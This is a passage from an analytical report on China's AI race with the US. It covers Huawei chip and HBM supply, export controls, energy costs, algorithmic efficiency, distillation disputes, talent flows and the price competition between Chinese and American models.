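HBM is currently an even tighter limit than silicon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, but estimates that only 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM.

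| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, or HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The split is uncertain, though the total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to an expected 100,000 in 2028. Even so, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

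These estimates leave out both Huawei's Chinese competitors and Nvidia's American ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes with Google, more than twice what Huawei will produce all year.

#### Stacking chips

Packaging joins the dies and memory into a finished chip, and Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience with simpler kinds of packaging. Huawei hopes to use this experience to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. US export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding two layers.

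Huawei says its first folded phone chip has 54% more transistors in the same area and uses 41% less power. But a phone chip is small and produces perhaps 10 watts of heat, while an AI accelerator produces hundreds. A stack also fails if either die is faulty, so if few single dies work, even fewer stacks will. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to ship a stacked chip with much denser layers in 2028.

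#### Getting software to run

Developers also have to make their programs run well on Huawei's chips. The most demanding users have tested Nvidia's software, CUDA, for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has been prone to crashes and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

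The software problem is probably easier to solve than the shortage of chips. Chinese labs have a strong reason to improve Huawei's CANN software when they can't buy Nvidia's chips, and reporting problems helps Huawei fix them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, large training runs on Chinese chips are already possible, though they may cost more.

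### When will China have EUV machines?

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, which give off extreme-ultraviolet light. Extremely precise mirrors then focus the light on the wafer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate the light but hadn't yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

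Making one working chip is much easier than running a factory. ASML had a prototype EUV machine in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared only in 2019. China should need less time, because it knows the approach works and has recruited former ASML engineers. Epoch AI expects China's effort to produce results only after 2030, and expects SMIC to stay at roughly a 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade.

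### Steps that one supplier controls

Other parts of the AI supply chain also depend on few suppliers, though EUV is the extreme case. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each part with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten suppliers scores 1,000. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

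| Step | Index | Main supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | ASML |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | China |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Several American companies |
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | About a dozen developers |

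The index scores companies and countries the same way. China has more than one gallium producer, but its government can restrict all of them at once, so a single score for the country is reasonable for this purpose.

Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing access to these materials altogether, because they make up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter. China has already used this leverage. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials.

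China's advantage in minerals may be easier to erode, though. Akimitsu finds that mineral production is concentrated mainly because of where companies built refineries, not where the minerals are. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries could build refineries too, and that would take much less time than building a competitor to ASML.

### The Big Fund's record

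The Chinese government has tried to break these dependencies by investing in chip companies, mainly through its national chip fund, the Big Fund, whose three rounds total 687 billion yuan. The fund backed several of the companies that China now relies on most, including SMIC, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC, and JCET, which used the support to buy a larger packaging company in Singapore in 2015. YMTC already uses the bonding technique that LogicFolding needs, though stacking memory is easier than stacking hot, complicated logic.

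It is hard to say how much of this the fund caused. SMIC existed long before the fund, and these companies also had support from local governments and from customers who couldn't buy from abroad.

The fund also had a serious corruption problem. In 2022 Chinese authorities began investigating its head, Ding Wenwu, and several others involved in managing its money. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, YMTC's parent company, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. By then Unigroup had defaulted on its debts and gone through bankruptcy.

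The best-known failure, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), was mostly a local one. The company started in 2017 with a plan to invest about 128 billion yuan. It hired a former senior TSMC executive and bought an advanced ASML machine, which it soon used as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out, local officials took over in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff the next year without ever producing chips for customers.

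HSMC's founders had little experience in the chip industry, and local officials eager for a factory failed to notice or didn't mind. Similar mistakes wasted money in electric cars, but dozens of other companies could already build a usable car, while few Chinese companies could run an advanced chip factory.

### Export controls and their reversals

The US had restricted Huawei since 2019, but broad controls on AI chips began in October 2022.

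| Date | What changed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | The US restricts chips above certain limits on speed and on links to other chips | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | The US restricts those chips too | Nvidia sells the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM | Chinese companies have already stockpiled about 13 million stacks |
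| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 | Legal sales stop |
| July 2025 | The US lets H20 sales resume | Beijing restricts imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the faster H200 | Beijing limits these imports too |
| 19 November 2026 | The US requires licences for large-scale access to advanced chips abroad | Chinese developers expect delays |

The first version of the US export controls left a large gap because it allowed sales of the H800, which was as fast as the banned H100 at calculations. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 of these chips in a year, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that made it famous. The H20 was far slower, but its fast memory made it very good for inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100 equivalents.

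The H200 matters more for training because it calculates as fast as the H100. About 900,000 of them would match Huawei's output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that loosening controls on this chip could significantly erode the American advantage.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, subject to some restrictions. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of their compute came from these rentals. Losing all of it would reduce their compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million.

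Distance matters little if a whole training run takes place inside one foreign data centre, though ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these distant chips for large runs. The reaction to the new rule suggests that the chips were important. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, may slip into 2027 for the same reason, although better American defences against distillation had already delayed it.

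These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in describing the controls as painful, since that might persuade Washington to relax them. But the accounts are consistent with a 7% fall in the price of renting a B300 in the weeks after the end of October, as data centres in Asia looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### Do the controls slow China down?

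Some critics of the controls argue that they speed up China's chip industry by giving it customers, and there is good evidence for this. SMIC has more orders than it can easily fill, and its profit in the third quarter of 2026 more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). During 2025 Huawei replaced Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China. Ma's article, in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible.

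The controls may have changed research as well. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often developers copied open-source AI projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The timing is consistent with an effect of the controls, but the Chinese government was promoting open source over the same period, and the success of Chinese open models probably attracted developers too.

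However, greater self-reliance doesn't mean more compute. If there were no export controls and China had bought a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would have gotten 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. Chinese chipmakers would have sold less, but Chinese AI developers would have had more computing power.

Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up the Big Fund in 2014, and has since limited imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Some of the boom at SMIC and Huawei would therefore have happened without the controls, and some is the result of Chinese policy.

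The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory seem the most effective. They are the main reason SMIC is stuck with older lithography, and they limit how fast Huawei can replace the chips that China can't buy. RAND argues that the effect will grow as training runs need larger clusters, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. The evidence suggests that the controls will slow Chinese AI until at least 2030. The extra sales could still leave China with a stronger chip industry after that, especially if its EUV machines work.

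### Cheap electricity

China's power supply is its clearest advantage in computing. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes an enormous power buildout, including floating wind turbines off the southern coast, and suggests that it could help China narrow the gap with the US. American data centres often have to wait for power because the grid can't connect new supply quickly.

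Huawei's chips need that extra power. The Horinger data centre uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but Huawei's 910C also appears, from published specifications, to use about twice as much energy per calculation as Nvidia's B200.

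Industrial electricity is 30% to 60% cheaper in China, so a data centre there that uses twice as much power for the same computing has an electricity bill between 20% lower and 40% higher. Cheap power therefore roughly offsets the inefficiency of today's Ascend chips. That may not last, because Nvidia says its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one.

Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100-equivalent costs about $1,500 a year, or $7,400 over five years, not counting cooling. Free electricity would save only around a tenth of the combined cost of building the site and powering it for five years.

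China's power advantage mostly lets it run many inefficient chips at once. Matching OpenAI's December 2025 compute with Horinger's chips would take about 3.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. China could supply that much power without great difficulty, but making the chips would take two years of Huawei's production at its 2026 rate. The power advantage would matter much more if American companies had to leave chips idle for lack of grid connections, because that would slow the US even if China's chip output stayed the same.

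## Can clever methods make up for less computing power?

Better methods have kept Chinese developers within months of the frontier on far less computing power, but they probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. American developers improve their methods too, and have more computing power to test new ones.

Independent Chinese developers face a shortage at least that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

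### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers combine it with the amount of compute to get "effective compute":

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods are six times as efficient as last year's, a training run of 10^25 operations now achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^25 a year ago.

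Sixfold a year is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They compared models within three families that Meta had trained, each with a single recipe but different amounts of compute. This showed how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. Their formula is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. The three families gave very different values of k, so the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to 50-fold.

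Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of this gain may come from better training data. Data is harder to copy than algorithms because developers often publish their algorithms but rarely their data.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that a large part of the recent gains in AI capabilities came from better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The figure is for a single training run, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so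 it leaves out earlier experiments.

### Why both sides gain

Suppose a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has a tenth of the training compute. If those methods become six times as efficient each year and neither gets more compute, the follower needs 15 months to reach the leader's present level, because methods take that long to become ten times as efficient. If both also double their training compute every year, the follower needs 11 months.

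Chinese models have usually trailed by less than that. At a growth rate of sixfold a year, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to only two to three times less effective compute. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by concentrating their chips on a few training runs or by distilling American models.

The compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities may also fall by more than sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that most of this result came from a few unusually inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which later developers could easily match with much less compute.

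The leader benefits from its extra compute mainly through experiments, which take up most of the compute at AI labs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, a developer with the same staff as its rival but a tenth of the research compute improves its methods only about 35% as fast. It would need six to seven times as much research labour to keep up. The model's exponents are guesses, but having less compute probably does slow progress to some degree.

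AI now does some of the research, which also favours whoever has the best models. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic probably expanded its research compute at the same time. Either way, a developer with fewer chips and weaker models is at a disadvantage.

Some methods also save more compute at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A developer with only enough computing power for small tests may reject a method that would have been worthwhile in a large run.

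A shortage of compute gives researchers a strong reason to use it efficiently. It may also make them more willing to take risks, since a failed experiment wastes less compute in a smaller training run than in a larger one. Even so, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To overtake the leader, Chinese developers would have to innovate faster than it does, and there is little sign that they do.

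### How Chinese developers save compute

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 both rely on three main ways of saving compute.

The first is a sparse design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or part of a word). In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and the model picks a few of these for each token. K3, for example, picks 16 of its 896 experts.

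The saving in training is large. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, or about 10^25 operations. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would have needed 33 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a sparse model is usually weaker than a dense one of the same total size. The servers also have to hold all the experts in memory, including the idle ones.

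V4's pretraining used about 10^25 operations, which Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could complete in about five days at the speed assumed earlier. Most Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations, about ten times as many as V4's pretraining used. The gap in final training runs may therefore be smaller than the gap in total compute, and some of the American lead probably comes from better methods, data and reinforcement learning.

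The second saving is in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. The model also keeps a cache of information about earlier tokens, which fills up memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines two kinds of attention. One compresses the cache and uses only the most relevant entries, while the other compresses it much more heavily and uses all of them.

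The third is lower precision. Storing a parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the memory it needs but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Developers limit this loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns to tolerate it.

| Method | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse experts | 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters active | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion active |
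| Cheaper attention, at a million tokens | 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek V3.2 | Up to 6.3 times faster generation |
| Low precision | 4-bit parameters in the experts | Mostly 4-bit parameters, from fine-tuning onward |

The attention savings apply to running the model on very long texts, so they don't mean V4 took 73% less compute to train. They still help with training indirectly, because reinforcement learning has the model generate many long answers. The smaller cache is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Lower precision has mostly saved memory so far. *DeepSeek-V4* says its 4-bit format runs no faster than 8-bit on current chips, though it could be a third more efficient on future ones.

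Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3's design, training and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' sixfold a year, though well within their range. The two figures may not cover the same things, and Moonshot calculated its own figure.

The best-known Chinese efficiency gain looks bigger. DeepSeek V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on faster chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But this comparison overstates DeepSeek's gain because Llama was one of the inefficient models in the dispute over MIRI's estimate.

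DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their models trail the best ones. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates a gap of three to six months in reasoning, and Moonshot says K3 is behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much came from distillation?

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the finished solutions of a more capable "teacher" model, so it needs less trial and error. Developers can use their own models as teachers. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate models to specialize in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into V4. The international dispute is about Chinese companies using American models as teachers.

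A student can learn a lot this way, but small students learn less. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that learned from it:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
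| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, compared with 33 trillion for pretraining V4. But distillation doesn't replace pretraining, which the student models had already been through.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills by a factor of several, but less than ten. The reduction can be far larger for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. However, distilled models tend to recall facts less well, and developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to get the best results.

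In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their joint advisory (2026) calls this extraction, known as distillation, the core of the companies' AI strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened to retaliate if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

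Billions of tokens could make a real difference in the later stages of training. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on seven China-based labs measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found wide use of distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, describes how Shanghai researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents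 contain no instruction for companies to use American models.

The examples in the story mostly involve smaller models, so they are better evidence that distillation is common than that the best Chinese models depend on it. Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap, and each side has an interest in its own account. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

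Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and the model's delay is some of the best evidence that distillation matters at the frontier. But in The Business Times's report, only one anonymous source partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. A shortage of compute could also have delayed the model, since it has about 3 trillion parameters.

Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu said a new design let the model match others three to four times as large. If Zhipu is right, its own research can make up for some of what it loses when distillation gets harder.

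Distillation probably explains a substantial part of the narrowing of the gap in early 2026, but not most of it. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's designs do reduce the computing power needed, and a developer can't get a new attention mechanism just by collecting another model's answers.

### Papers, products and people

Chinese developers also learn from published research, and other researchers learn from theirs. In 2024 Jordan and colleagues published Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot then made it work on models with a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek used it for V4. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because older training software happened to suit Muon, and proposes changes intended to make the method more flexible and less computationally demanding for other developers.

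Competitors can learn from a finished product even if its maker publishes little. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months. They knew the approach worked, so they could put far more effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

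Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. But even a lab that understood an advance immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would use that time to improve further.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and the US has attracted many who trained in China. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker covers researchers with papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had first degrees from China and 18% from the US, but 42% worked in the US and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% of the top fifth worked in the US and 11% in China. The latest figures are four years old, and the tracker leaves out people who work on unpublished projects at frontier labs.

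Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions still stay there, according to Epoch AI, which thinks pay is part of the reason. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some do return to China, including Tencent's Yao Shunyu. One experienced researcher can save a lab months of failed experiments, so even a few returns could matter.

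### Is American secrecy closing these routes?

Secrecy has made copying harder. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

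American labs have also become more open in one way. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published charts of their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Labs had previously treated these figures as highly sensitive. Competitors can learn from the charts that more progress is possible, but not how to achieve it, so the charts help them much less than a published paper or a released model would.

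Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's own measure of capability. Chinese developers can't distill a model until they can use it, so they will fall further behind if American labs wait longer before releasing their best models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, still publish detailed reports and release their models' parameters, so American labs can probably learn more from Chinese papers than Chinese labs can from American ones. But Chinese labs can hire people who know how American models work, and the US can't easily stop that without making itself less attractive to foreign researchers.

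## Which parts of the electric-car method work for AI?

The electric-car method works for making AI cheap, spreading its use and building it into machines. It works much less well for developing the most capable models, because American AI developers haven't hesitated the way foreign carmakers did, and Chinese companies can't freely buy the technology they need most.

| Condition | Electric cars | Frontier AI | Does the likeness hold? |
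| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant leaders | Most foreign carmakers were slow to start | American developers invest heavily and cut prices | Only for open-weight models |
| Foreign technology for sale | Equipment, parts and a Tesla factory | Papers and people, but not the best chipmaking machines | Partly |
| Costs fall with output | Battery makers learned by producing more | Better methods matter more than volume | Weakly |
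| Slow-moving target | Petrol cars were a mature product | The best models change every few months | No |
| Demand the state can create | Rebates, licence plates and public fleets | Public buyers want useful AI more than the best AI | For use only |
| Customers who accept "good enough" | Many drivers do | They do for most tasks, but pay more for hard ones | Partly |

### A hundred models and a price war

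AI in China has already gone through much of the same sequence as electric cars. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off what people in China call the Hundred Model War. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and ChinaTalk describes many of them as nearly identical. Competition cut the price of API access, which lets other companies' software use a model, by more than 90%. Models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024.

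China then built more data centres than it could use. More than 500 new ones were proposed in 2023 and 2024, many outside the western provinces that the national plan favoured. Many data centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and backers have since scrapped more than 100 projects. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that the country's many rival AI models had wasted a lot of resources, especially computing power.

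This kind of waste does more harm in AI than it did in cars. A half-empty car factory doesn't take batteries away from BYD, but a frontier developer can't use chips that sit idle in someone else's data centre. Many of those chips were probably too weak or too scattered to train a large model anyway.

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's large number of AI developers is a strength. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, while three companies largely make up the American frontier, so China could lose one or two developers and still compete. Newcomers can also gain users quickly. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from dozens of companies.

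Competition among many companies helped China in electric cars too, but carmakers didn't have to share a fixed supply of chips. If ten Chinese developers had split all of China's compute equally at the start of 2026, each would have had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what OpenAI was using.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Chinese developers then looked for customers abroad, as carmakers had. In March 2026 Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones on Hugging Face, with about 41% of downloads. People can download a model without using it, so OpenRouter's traffic is better evidence of use. In the week to 22 November, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. One DeepSeek model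 processed 65 trillion, nearly a third of all tokens on the platform.

These figures leave out chatbots, cloud platforms, developers' direct sales and models that companies run on their own computers, so they aren't global market shares. Marketplace customers are probably also more sensitive to price than a bank with an OpenAI contract.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens on the platform in late November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. At those shares, a token from a closed model cost, on average, roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers are Chinese, and 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) puts their combined share of open-weight tokens at 83%.

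Chinese goods show a milder version of this pattern. Boullenois and colleagues find that, for many products, China's gains in market share are about twice as large by volume as by value.

AI customers seem to buy the cheapest adequate model for some jobs and the best model for others. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) cites a Los Angeles entrepreneur who said that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Claude on about 70% of his daily work. Someone who buys a cheap car uses it for every trip, but a company can send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to Claude. American developers can therefore keep most of the revenue even if they lose most of the volume.

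In August, Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories on OpenRouter. Writing software to a plan is the largest category by spending. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

On the hardest scientific tasks, the best American models have scored nearly twice as high as the best Chinese one. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks 98% of customers have no reason to pay 10 to 20 times more for a model that is 1% or 2% better, which would be a good argument if the gap were that small.

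### American developers cut prices too

Many established carmakers dismissed electric cars for years, but American AI developers responded to cheap Chinese models within months. By late August, OpenAI had announced price cuts of 80% and 20% for two of its smaller models, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise. In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5 (Mills, 2026, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*).

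OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna the same day, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had looked cheap at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

By October, some strong American models were probably cheaper to use than their nearest Chinese rival. Moonshot charged the same per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi generated 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, and cost $2.11 per task.

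On the revised index, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored nine points higher than Kimi. GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.96 per task. The cost figures for Kimi and the OpenAI models come from different versions of the test, so they are only roughly comparable.

Other tests give similar results. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on a private test of office work, but it cost more to run and took nearly an hour per task. Fronset's *GPT-6 Luna Ties GPT-6 Sol on Financial Scenario Analysis* puts Luna's cost at $0.0017 per run and GLM-5.3's at $0.14, with no clear difference in quality. This is one narrow test by a small company, so the 80-fold difference may not be typical.

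Chinese developers are no longer the only ones who can offer low prices, but not all American models are cheap. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04. DeepSeek's small models also kept their lead in volume after Luna came out.

American companies did leave the market for open-weight models fairly uncontested. They kept their best models closed, partly because free copies would undercut their own sales. Established carmakers had a similar reason to avoid electric cars, which would have competed with their petrol models. Chinese developers moved into open-weight models and now dominate them. This is the closest parallel in AI so far to the opening that Chinese carmakers found.

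The price war could also help China indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for American training runs. So far, customers have responded to lower prices by using much more AI. From January to late November, the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84%, but total spending grew 8.4-fold. Since early October, however, weekly spending hasn't kept up with use. If the same happens beyond OpenRouter, cheap Chinese models could slow American progress at the frontier even if they don't get any closer to it.

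### What Chinese companies can't buy

Early Chinese solar companies could buy their production equipment abroad, and Tesla brought a whole factory to Shanghai. Chinese AI developers can still read published research and hire people with American experience, but they can't buy EUV machines, and they can get the best Nvidia chips only in limited numbers or illegally.

Chinese developers also have no equivalent of Tesla to compete with at home, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. A video creator in Chengdu told Liu that he reached Claude through a virtual private network, paid through an intermediary, and kept losing his accounts. Anthropic's policy protects Chinese developers from a strong competitor, much as the approved battery list once protected CATL, but without any action by Beijing. It also reduces the kind of pressure that Chinese officials hoped to create by inviting Tesla.

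Frontier AI also changes much faster than petrol cars did. Carmakers could spend years learning to match a petrol car, but Chinese AI developers have to match models that may be out of date before their own are ready. The prices they have to match may become outdated just as quickly. When Elon Musk's xAI released a model in September and advertised its value for money, rivals wiped out much of its advantage within 24 hours.

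### Does making more of it help?

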